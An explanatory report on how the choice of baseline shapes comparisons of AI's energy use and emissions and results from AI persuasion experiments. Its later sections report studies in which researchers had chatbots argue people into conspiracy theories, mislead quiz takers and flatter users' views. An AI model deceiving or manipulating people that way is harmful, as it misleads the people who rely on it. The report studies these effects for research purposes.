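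A single search is the wrong baseline for these requests. At 150 watt-hours, a programming task uses 500 times as much energy as a 0.3 watt-hour search, but nobody could finish the task with one search. The alternatives are for a programmer to do the work by hand, to use a simpler tool, or to leave the work undone. A reasoning answer might replace a series of searches. To use no more energy than those searches, a 3.91 watt-hour answer would have to replace about 13 of them if each takes 0.3 watt-hours, or about 98 if each takes 0.04.

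### What a search should include

A search engine's servers do only part of the work of finding something out. The user may also open several web pages, each of which uses energy on other servers. Counting that energy would raise the baseline for some searches but not most. More than two-thirds of Google searches in the United States end without a click, according to a June 2026 news item that ran beside Tech Newsday's *AI workloads driving surge in data centre electricity use, report finds*.

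The user's own device probably matters more. In 2009, Google said that a personal computer used more energy during a search than Google did. Sustainability by numbers' *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025) equates a Gemini prompt with 17 seconds of running a laptop, which implies a laptop of about 50 watts. Suppose someone needs three minutes to search and read the results, or one minute to ask a chatbot and read its answer. The laptop uses 2.5 watt-hours in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Adding 0.3 for the search and 0.24 for the prompt gives totals of 2.8 and about 1.1, so using the chatbot takes less than half the energy. If the person then spends three more minutes checking the chatbot's answer, its total rises to about 3.6, which is more than the search used.

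In both cases the data centre uses less energy than the laptop does while the person is at the screen. But the laptop's energy affects the comparison only if the choice of route changes how long the laptop is on. Someone who works at a computer all day will leave it running after getting the answer, so the two routes differ only in server energy.

Search engines now also produce AI answers. Epoch AI mentions this as one reason a search today might use more energy than in 2009, despite better hardware. If a traditional search uses 0.04 watt-hours and the AI answer above the results uses as much as a Gemini prompt (0.24 watt-hours), the whole search uses 0.28 watt-hours. The ratio of chatbot energy to search energy then falls from 6 to 0.86. This calculation is only illustrative, since Google has not published the energy use of its AI answers, which may come from a smaller model.

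A person choosing today between a chatbot and a search engine needs the post-AI baseline, which here is a search that includes an AI answer. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so their energy total should include those searches.

### Human writers as the baseline

Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) used a very different baseline, a human writer, in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*. They estimated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas per page. To get the human figure, they took a person's total annual emissions and assigned a share to the time spent writing. An average US resident emits about 15 tonnes a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, so its share is about 1,400 grams. A ratio of 1,500 implies about one gram for the AI.

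The writer's 15 tonnes of emissions come from things such as heating, food and travel, which continue even if a chatbot writes the page. The chatbot's gram therefore adds to the 1,400 grams instead of replacing them. Like the experts in the biology tests, the human writer is a standard for comparison, not a counterfactual, so the ratio cannot show how much emissions would fall if people wrote less.

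If a person's emissions are divided among their activities, the same method has to apply to both sides of the comparison. A defender could justify the method on the grounds that carbon accounts routinely divide totals this way and that each hour of a person's emissions has to be assigned to something. The AI-written page must then include the emissions of the person using the AI for the time they spend writing the prompt, reading the page and correcting it. If this takes ten minutes, the page is assigned about 285 grams, and its advantage shrinks from 1,500 times to about five.

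A better reply is to count only the equipment and leave out the energy that supports the person's life. Fifty minutes on a 50-watt laptop takes about 42 watt-hours, while a chatbot answer of similar length takes about 0.34, still less than a hundredth as much. Ten minutes of prompting and correcting on the same laptop brings the total for the AI-written page to almost 9 watt-hours, about a fifth of the energy of writing it without the chatbot. This saves energy only if the laptop is turned off 40 minutes earlier. If its owner moves on to other work, the chatbot adds about a third of a watt-hour.

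All of these calculations assume that a person would have written the page without the chatbot. Because chatbots make text easy to produce, people also use them for pages that nobody would otherwise have written. For those pages the baseline is zero, and all of the energy the chatbot uses to write them is additional.

### Seconds of television

Companies often compare the energy used by an AI request to that of a household appliance. Elsworth and colleagues equate the median Gemini prompt with watching less than nine seconds of television, and Altman compared a ChatGPT query to running an oven for just over a second. Sustainability by numbers also offers the comparison of running a microwave for one second or a fridge for six. Most people don't know what a watt-hour is, so these comparisons help them judge whether asking chatbots fewer questions is worth the trouble.

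But people don't choose between asking Gemini for a recipe and watching nine seconds of television, so the comparison doesn't measure how the request changes total energy use. It shows that a prompt uses little energy, and it would show the same even if a search could find the recipe with a sixth of the energy.

The two figures also cover different equipment. The nine-second figure includes the electricity used by the television set but not by the studios, networks or data centres that deliver the programme, while the Gemini figure includes the data centre but leaves out the screen.

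Household comparisons also depend on the request. A short video at Bahi's reference value uses about as much energy as a 100-watt television does in 75 minutes, and a coding agent's task uses as much as the television does in an hour and a half. Ritchie calculates that a hundred ordinary questions a day take about 30 watt-hours, roughly what the average American uses in just over a minute when industry and commerce are included. In Ritchie's calculation for agents, someone who assigns 24 tasks a day, at an assumed 100 watt-hours each, uses 2,400 watt-hours. That is about one tumble dryer cycle, or around 7% of the average American's daily electricity use.

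## Comparing AI's total electricity use and emissions

An ordinary text prompt uses about a third of a watt-hour, while the IEA (2026) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) in 2025. Both figures can be right because text prompts account for very little of the total. The IEA calculates that even if people sent ten billion prompts a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and each used 1 watt-hour, they would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, adds that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the adults on Earth could read in a year.

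Much of the 485 TWh is not used for AI, since data centres also run email, streaming and company software. The IEA counts AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of specialised chips, separately. It expects them to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, which implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025. Using 150 TWh in a year would take about 410 billion 1-watt-hour prompts a day, or 50 for everyone alive. It would take 2.7 billion coding-agent tasks a day at 150 watt-hours each. Training, video and business software presumably use a large part of the electricity, but the companies that publish a figure per prompt have not said how they will divide their planned capacity among these uses.

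Sustainability by numbers puts ten prompts a day at about 0.03% of the average Briton's electricity use, but it also expects the growth of data centres to be a challenge, particularly for local grids.

### One total, four comparisons

The 2025 total looks negligible or very large depending on what it is compared with.

| Comparison | Result | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity use | Slightly more than 1.5% | How much attention data centres deserve in global energy policy |
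| Growth in world electricity use in 2025 | About 8% | How much new supply to plan for |
| Electricity use in regions with many data centres | As much as 20–30% | Whether to connect another one, and who pays for the grid |
| CO2 emissions of aviation | Less than a fifth | Where the large sources of emissions are |

The second row is based on two figures from the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*: data centres added about 70 TWh of demand in 2025, and world demand grew by 3%. Three per cent of world demand is roughly 830 TWh. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% that year, so they probably account for about 50 of the 70 TWh.

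The IEA expects data centres to cause slightly less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030. In advanced economies the share is more than 20%, according to NS Energy, because demand there had been flat or falling for years. A share of growth therefore depends on how much other demand grows. If other demand stopped growing, data centres would account for all of the growth without using any more electricity than forecast.

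World averages are of little use to a local grid operator. The Journal reports a forecast that data centres and other new technology will use 31% of Ireland's electricity by 2034. In Alberta, Canada, data-centre developers asked for 16 gigawatts of connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts. Requests are a poor guide to future demand, though. By January 2026, large customers in Texas had asked for over 230 gigawatts, compared with a record peak demand of 85 gigawatts, and developers will never build many of those projects.

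These projections date from April 2026. The IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), published in November, is the place to check for revisions.

### Comparisons with other industries and countries

The aviation row compares 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year from data centres' electricity, the figure given in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), with a round figure of a billion tonnes for aviation. The ranking reverses if the two are compared by electricity use, because aircraft burn fuel and use almost no electricity.

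The Star also reports that data centres will use about 3% of global energy by 2030, but the IEA's projection is 3% of global electricity. Electricity is only part of the energy people use. The IEA's figures imply that data centres would use about 0.8% of the energy delivered to final users, so the newspaper's wording makes the share almost four times too large.

A comparison with Japan has a similar weakness. Data centres are projected to use 945 TWh in 2030, slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption. But Japan uses about 19 exajoules (EJ) of energy of all kinds, and 945 TWh is only 3.4 EJ, or 18% of that (1 EJ is about 278 TWh). The 18% is somewhat too low, because power stations burn more energy than they deliver as electricity. Both comparisons also use 2030 projections for data centres but current figures for Japan.

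Mixing years can make emissions look smaller too. The IEA projects that data centres will cause around 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's emissions by then. That is 0.8% of the 41.6 billion tonnes that The Star reports for the whole world, but the world total is from a recent year. If world emissions halve by 2035, data centres' share will be 1.7%.

Comparisons between industries also depend on which emissions are counted. Carbon accounts separate a company's direct emissions (Scope 1) from those of the electricity it buys (Scope 2) and those of its supply chain (Scope 3). An airline's emissions are mostly direct, whereas a data centre on the grid has few direct emissions, so a ranking by Scope 1 would make data centres look almost clean. If a data centre replaces grid electricity with power from its own gas turbines, emissions move from Scope 2 to Scope 1,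 even if the total stays the same. The aviation figure above excludes emissions from refining the fuel and warming from contrails, and the data-centre figure excludes emissions from making the chips.

Even a fair comparison between AI's emissions and aviation's may be irrelevant to a particular decision. A regulator considering a gas plant for a data centre has to weigh the plant's costs, benefits and emissions, and aviation's emissions are the same whatever the regulator decides. Any airline could likewise excuse its emissions by comparing them with those of aviation as a whole, and the aviation industry could compare its own with those of road transport.

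The size of other industries is more relevant to someone with a limited budget for cutting emissions, but the cost of each cut also matters. Aviation emits more than data centres, but an expensive measure that cut aviation's emissions by 1% would save only 10 million tonnes. If data-centre operators could cheaply avoid a tenth of their emissions, they would save 18 million tonnes.

### Location-based and market-based accounting

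Companies calculate the emissions from their electricity use in two main ways. Location-based accounting uses the emissions of the local grid. Market-based accounting adjusts for the clean power a company buys by contract, even if that power does not reach its data centres.

Google's figure of 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent per prompt is market-based. (CO2 equivalent includes other greenhouse gases, weighted by their warming effect.) Elsworth and colleagues do not state a location-based total, but the grid figures in their paper give about 0.09 grams, which confirms the number others have reported.

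| | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per kilowatt-hour, 2024 | 345 g | 94 g |
| Electricity for one prompt (0.24 Wh) | 0.083 g | 0.023 g |
| Making the hardware, and direct emissions | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
| Total per prompt | 0.093 g | 0.033 g |

Google's clean-power contracts therefore cut the reported footprint of a prompt by almost two-thirds, but they make less difference to the trend. Elsworth and colleagues report that market-based emissions per prompt fell 44-fold in a year, and their figures imply a 35-fold fall in location-based emissions. Most of the improvement came from using less energy per prompt.

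Whether a company's reported total emissions rise or fall can depend on the accounting method. Between 2023 and 2024, Google's market-based emissions per kilowatt-hour fell from 135 to 94 grams, while its location-based figure fell only from 366 to 345. The combined electricity use of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta grew by 20% in 2024. A company with Google's emission factors and 20% growth in electricity use would report a 16% fall in market-based emissions and a 13% rise in location-based emissions.

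Comparisons of emissions need to use the same accounting method for both sides. A Gemini prompt uses about as much electricity as nine seconds of television, so on the same grid they cause about the same emissions. Counting Google's clean-energy contracts for the prompt alone makes its electricity look almost four times as clean as the television's.

Market-based accounting rewards companies for paying for clean power, which can help developers finance new plants. But a data centre may need electricity when the wind isn't blowing, and gas or coal plants then supply it. The IEA reports that data-centre companies have signed renewable contracts equivalent to almost half of the sector's consumption, but its generation figures imply that renewables physically supply only about 30%. Google and Microsoft aim to match their use with clean power hour by hour by 2030, which would remove much of the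 timing mismatch.

A company could match its electricity use with clean power every hour without its contracts adding any clean power. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner is restarting, so that contract probably adds generation. Amazon has a contract for power from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, which was already running. Unless the plant would otherwise have closed, the contract mostly changes who can claim the plant's output.

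### Assigning emissions and estimating a change

Both accounting methods divide past emissions among electricity users, which is useful for tracking a company's emissions over time. Estimating how much lower emissions would have been without AI requires a counterfactual, which neither method provides.

The difference can be large. Suppose a data centre uses 1 TWh a year, with Google's average emission factors, and that gas power emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and coal power 950.

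| Method or assumption | Emissions a year |
|---|---|
| Location-based share | 345,000 tonnes |
| Market-based share | 94,000 tonnes |
| Change if gas plants run more | 400,000 tonnes |
| Change if coal plants run more | 950,000 tonnes |
| Change if the project brings enough new wind and storage to supply it | Close to zero |

The plants that respond to the extra demand determine which of the last three rows applies. Ars Technica's *Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x* (2025) reports that US electricity use in 2025 was running nearly 4% above the previous year's, and that coal's share of generation was up by about 20% as of May. This suggests that coal met some of the new demand, but not that AI caused all of the increase. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that air conditioners, heat pumps and appliances also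 pushed up demand worldwide in 2025.

Gas turbines are in short supply, and delivery can take around five years, so a data centre that buys one may leave another buyer without. If that buyer keeps an old coal plant open instead, AI has raised emissions at a plant with no connection to any data centre. An analyst who counts only the new turbine's emissions will miss the coal plant's added emissions.

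The analyst also has to decide which data centres companies would have built without AI. The IEA's figures support at least three estimates of how much AI will add to electricity use in 2030.

| World without the extra AI | AI's addition in 2030 |
|---|---|
| No AI-focused data centres exist | 465 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres stay at their 2025 level | About 315 TWh |
| All data centres keep growing at 12% a year from 2024 | About 125 TWh |

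The 12% in the last row is the average growth over the five years to 2024, from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. That period includes the first years of the chatbot boom, so the baseline contains some AI and the result is probably too low. The first row assumes nobody would have used the same money and grid connections for other computing. That seems unlikely, since Kauf projects that conventional data centres will grow by 40% between 2025 and 2030 even while competing with AI for both. On the other hand, the first row omits any AI that runs in conventional data centres. The middle row suits decisions about future expansion, because the data centres of 2025 already exist.

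Whether people would otherwise have used a search engine matters little here, because text prompts are such a small part of the total.

Economic growth from AI could have a much larger effect. If AI makes people richer, they will travel more and buy more goods. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 6 to 19 EJ, compared with 2.5 to 6 EJ for all data centres. The estimate depends on uncertain forecasts of AI's effect on output, and the IEA says the AI-driven part is hard to separate from growth already in its baseline.

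In advanced economies, whether AI appears to raise energy demand depends on the baseline. The IEA expects their demand to fall by 2035 on current trends, but to stay at today's level in its highest case for AI-driven growth. In that case, AI adds nothing compared with today's demand but cancels the whole reduction expected on current trends.

### Claims that AI will save more than it uses

The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI, such as adjusting industrial processes, managing heating in buildings and planning transport routes, could save over 13 EJ a year by 2035. That is about 3% of the energy delivered to final users and roughly three times the IEA's central projection for data centres' energy use. People who argue that AI will save at least as much energy as it uses can cite this comparison.

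But the data-centre figure is a projection based on equipment shipments and construction projects, while the savings are a potential that depends on wide adoption within ten years. The IEA scaled the savings up from case studies and leaves them out of its main scenarios. Under its central projection, about a third of the potential savings would have to be achieved to offset the energy used by all data centres.

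Estimates of energy savings also depend on the baseline. Suppose a factory uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year, and an AI control system would cut this to 92. The supplier advertises a saving of 8 gigawatt-hours. If the factory would otherwise have installed an ordinary control system and used 95, the AI saves only 3. Cheaper production may then lead the factory to make 2% more, which raises its energy use to about 93.8 and leaves a saving of 1.2. The energy used to run the AI reduces the saving further. However, if the extra output replaces goods from a less efficient factory, the total saving could be larger than 1.2.

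The rebound effect is economists' term for the extra use that follows a saving. The IEA lists it as a further uncertainty in its savings estimate. AI itself may be an example, since AI-focused data centres have kept using more electricity even though the energy used per task has fallen steeply.

The type of AI that produces the savings also matters. Most of the potential comes from specialised tools for running equipment, which factories could adopt without anyone building data centres for chatbots or video. Crediting AI with those savings makes sense when assessing the technology as a whole, but for a decision about one data centre, only savings that would not happen without it are relevant. The accounts should also include uses that raise emissions, such as helping to find and produce oil and gas, which the IEA lists among its examples of AI in the energy sector.

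The IEA warns against adding its estimates into a single net effect, because they differ in scope and certainty. The total could be either a net saving or a net increase. With 14 EJ of savings, the low estimates for data centres and economic growth give a net saving of about 5.5 EJ in 2035, and the high estimates give a net increase of about 11 EJ. Both results assume that the savings happen in full, and adoption on that scale would probably raise the other two figures too. The results also cover energy rather than emissions, which could rise despite a net energy saving if AI saved mostly clean electricity and coal met the new demand.

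## Choosing the control condition in persuasion experiments

A persuasion experiment measures how much a message or conversation changes what people believe or do. Researchers have used such experiments to test whether chatbots can shift political opinions, spread conspiracy theories or protect people against false rumours. They answer different questions depending on which of the usual control conditions they choose.

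| Control condition | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No message, or a chat about something else | The whole effect of the persuasion |
| Static text | What conversation adds to reading |
| Human persuader | Whether AI persuades better than people do |
| Search engine | How asking a chatbot differs from looking things up |

### No message or an unrelated chat

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real UK petitions. The control group used the same interface to chat about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Because both groups talked to an AI, any difference in signatures comes from what the AI was trying to achieve. If the control group does nothing or watches a video, the difference also includes any effect of chatting with an AI.

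*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used neither kind of control group. In its first study, 1,092 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Both chatbots were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with the safeguards removed. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating the theory again. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

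The 13.7-point rise and the 12.1-point fall are both changes from participants' own starting beliefs. Random assignment supports a comparison between the two groups, which moved about 26 points apart, but it doesn't show how much of that gap each chatbot caused. If simply spending time on a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 3 points, the arguments for the theory would have added only 10.7 points, and the arguments against it would have removed 15.1. Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI was as good at raising belief as at lowering it, but this is true only if belief would have stayed level without any persuasion.

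Beliefs often change during an experiment even without the treatment. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave some US voters AI-written material that refuted false election rumours in advance (prebunking). The control group got AI-written material on more neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real articles that made the false claims. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumours fell by about 0.13 points in the prebunking group and rose by about 0.19 in the control group. Prebunking therefore lowered belief by about 0.32 points relative to the control, more than twice what a before-and-after comparison of the prebunking group alone would suggest.

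Outside events can distort a before-and-after comparison even more. Linegar and colleagues questioned the same voters again after the 2024 presidential election. The estimated gap between Republicans' and other voters' confidence in the national count had shifted by about one point, because people trust elections more when their side wins. Before the election, prebunking had raised confidence by only 0.16 points. Without a control group, the researchers could easily have mistaken the effect of the election result for an effect of prebunking.

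The 13.7-point result in the conspiracy study is good evidence that a model can mislead people who talk to it, but it doesn't show that the model misleads people more than existing propaganda does, because no participants watched a conspiracy video, read a website or talked to a human believer instead. To estimate the added harm, researchers would need a comparison group that got the existing propaganda. They would also need to know how many people encounter propaganda from models and from existing sources outside an experiment, which depends partly on how much false content is already in circulation. The study also excluded people with firm views, who may be harder to move in either direction.

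Costello and colleagues ran two further studies that are more informative about safeguards, because the baseline is another version of the same model. Standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points, not significantly less than the version without them. When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by just 4.8 points, but it still lowered belief by 11.2 points when it argued against the theory. These were separate studies, so their participants may have differed. But any tendency for beliefs to drift on their own should have been similar in all three, and it can't easily explain why only the increase in belief shrank.

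Participants who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory then learned that it had misled them, and a second chatbot corrected its false claims. In the first study, this lowered their belief by 17.7 points from its level after the first conversation, leaving it 5.8 points below its level before that conversation. The effect can therefore be reversed, at least when the correction comes immediately and covers every false claim. People misled by a chatbot at home would rarely get such a correction.

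### A static text

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model that tried to change their mind. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In two of the experiments, other participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the model.

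| Model | Effect of static message | Effect of conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | about 9.0 points | 2.9 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 10.5 points | 3.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by 9 points compared with no persuasion, but by only 2.9 points more than a short static message, which moved them by 6.1. The message alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the effect, and campaigns could distribute such messages long before chatbots existed. They describe conversation as 41% more persuasive than the static message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, although the GPT-4o figures don't quite agree, since 2.9 is 48% of 6.1.

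Both versions came from the same model, so the difference isn't due to one writer being better than another. But the average conversation took nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about one. Some of the extra 3 points may come from spending longer with more arguments, rather than from being able to reply. A control group that read a nine-minute article would help separate these effects.

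In a prebunking experiment, Linegar and colleagues had GPT-4o write articles refuting election rumours, then gave the same articles to a GPT-4o chatbot as the basis for its conversations. The chatbot could also add official facts about election security and answer questions, but the core content and the model were the same in both versions. The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, but the chatbot had a larger estimated effect on trust in elections.

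However, the experiment was not designed to detect a small difference between formats. Only 624 of the 5,432 participants were in the article version, because Linegar and colleagues mainly wanted a precise estimate for the chatbot. By a rough calculation from their published standard error, the margin of error on the difference between the two formats is about a third of a point, as large as the whole effect of prebunking. The result is still evidence against a very large advantage for conversation. But the experiment tested factual corrections, and conversation could matter more when a model is trying to change political opinions.

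Another difficulty is that people in a conversation help decide what it contains, whereas everyone who reads an article gets the same words. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot and are likely to have very different conversations with it. Random assignment identifies the effect of assigning people to a chatbot, but not the effect of any particular thing the chatbot said.

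The choice of control condition affects explanations of why chatbots persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructing a model to provide facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. They chose the instruction at random, so it caused the gain. But the instruction may have changed the tone and length of the replies as well as the number of facts in them, so the result doesn't prove that the facts made the difference.

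The choice of comparison also matters when researchers exclude people who paid little attention. Linegar and colleagues repeated their analysis without chatbot users who sent fewer than three messages and article readers who spent under five seconds on the pages, and found larger effects of prebunking. This is a reasonable check on whether prebunking works, but it would be a poor way to compare the two formats, because someone who sends three messages is probably more interested than someone who leaves a page open for five seconds.

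### A human persuader

The simplest comparison with humans keeps the format the same. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), people read messages by the early models GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, messages by members of the public, or neutral text. The AI messages moved support for policies by about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale compared with neutral text, but were only about as effective as the messages by members of the public, who had time to write theirs.

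In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; an earlier version listed Schoenegger first) compared AI and human persuaders in live conversations. They recruited 1,242 paid participants through the website Prolific, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

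Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when the persuader was human. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when persuaders argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when they argued for the wrong one. The group that took the quiz alone provides a second baseline for the same result.

| Persuader | Argued for | Correct answers | Change from taking the quiz alone |
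|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude | Right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human | Right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human | Wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude's misleading arguments lowered quiz takers' scores by 15.1 points compared with taking the quiz alone, but by only 7.3 points compared with hearing from a human who was also trying to mislead them. The first figure describes the harm from a deceptive chatbot where there would otherwise be no deception, while the second is closer to the added harm if the chatbot replaces a human deceiver.

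Including a control group without a persuader also changes how we interpret the share of people who followed the persuader. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did, so by that measure Claude was about 1.3 times as effective. But people who took the quiz alone still got about 30% of the questions wrong. Measured by how much each persuader lowered accuracy compared with this group, Claude was almost twice as effective.

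People answering alone were right 70% of the time, so there was more room to mislead them than to help them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues say this may partly explain why deception had larger effects.

Claude's lead over human persuaders also depended on the length of the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans' performance stayed steady. People became less willing to follow Claude after they had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, but rejecting a human's wrong answer made no clear difference. An experiment with one question would have found a larger AI advantage, and one with 20 questions might have found none.

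In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the AI had a significant advantage over human persuaders only when it was deceiving people, and not overall. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 34.7% of the time when DeepSeek argued for it, compared with 28.2% when humans did. But the follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues used those from the first study and compared only the types of question that both studies included. Because they did not assign people at random between the two studies, some of the difference could come from the participants rather than the persuader. The finding that Claude outdid human persuaders is therefore better supported than the one about DeepSeek.

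Paid online participants are a weak stand-in for professional campaigners. The human persuaders in the quiz were amateurs with a financial incentive. They typed about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, and could not search the web. A campaign can train its staff, test its messages on voters and discard the ones that fail. But professional experience may help less than expected. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which political practitioners were poor at predicting which messages would persuade the public.

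Chen, Kalla and colleagues used real campaign material as a stronger human baseline. In their first experiment, with 5,198 Americans, some participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower university fees. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that they should. The researchers chose this video because it had worked well in earlier research. A control group watched an unrelated video. Compared with that group, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

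Their second experiment used ordinary campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three issues. The chatbot again had no advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on one of the two measures. These comparisons replace a typed conversation with a video, so they change the medium as well as the persuader. That is acceptable if the aim is to compare what campaigns could do with AI to what they already do, since campaigns mostly use advertisements. The models are now old, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) extends the work to newer ones.

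An experiment in *Nature* appears to contradict this result. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

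The two findings use different baselines. Chen, Kalla and colleagues showed advertisements to a randomly chosen group in the same experiment. The "four times" figure comes from comparing the chatbot with the average effect of advertisements in other experiments, with other voters in other elections. That average may still be a fair guide, because it covers many advertisements and so is more typical of campaigning than a few that researchers picked. But the candidates, voters and ways of measuring opinion also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using AI.

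### A search engine

In the experiments above, the researchers usually told the AI to persuade people. But most people who ask a chatbot about politics are looking for information, and the worry is that it will give them false or biased answers. A search engine is a natural baseline for studying this use.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues tested this with 1,147 UK participants in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot or a search engine to research two of the four topics. The other two topics served as a second control, because the research could not have caused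 any change on them.

Researching a topic increased belief in true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The difference in this effect between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The results were similar for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

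That interval is too wide to establish that the two methods are equally good. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Their interval contains this whole range, which they take as support for no difference. To rule out a difference that matters, the interval would have to lie inside the range. Compared with search, a chatbot's benefit could be smaller by about a third of the average benefit of doing the research, or larger by about half of it. The trial is good evidence that chatbots don't leave people much worse informed than search does, but weaker evidence that the two do equally well.

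The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the result by saying that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". This compares what people knew after using a chatbot with what they knew before they did any research. The chatbots made almost no difference compared with search.

In two experiments reported in *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help, and asked them about crime rates or vaccine safety. In both experiments, people with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more or less than people who used Google.

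The relevant baseline depends on what people would do if they didn't ask a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 people just after the UK's 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users had asked about politics or current affairs, and the researchers estimate that these users made up to 13% of eligible voters. But more people got political information from television (54%) than from internet search (29%). A trial that compares chatbots with search doesn't measure the difference a chatbot makes to someone who would otherwise have watched the news or not looked for information at all.

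As in the misuse trials, the search group worked without the AI summaries that search engines now show. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the chatbots they tested lacked the web access that newer ones usually have. In a study of more than 17,000 Google results in Australia, the ADM+S Centre found AI summaries on political and news searches, even though Google had suggested they would be limited for news. A trial that repeated the comparison with current products would therefore compare two ways of using AI.

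In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues used an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot as the control. They compared it with versions instructed to flatter the user's views or argue for a particular view, and found no difference in belief in true and false statements. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where instructions mattered greatly. The discrepancy may be because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side. If it moved some people towards a false statement and others away from it, the average change could be close to zero even if individual beliefs changed. The conspiracy study separated the two directions.

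### Cost per persuaded voter

For a campaign with a fixed budget, the number of people it can persuade for the money matters more than the effect of one conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues therefore compared chatbots with existing methods by cost, estimating $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for video advertisements. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), which reports on the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, gives the chatbot range as $48 to $75.

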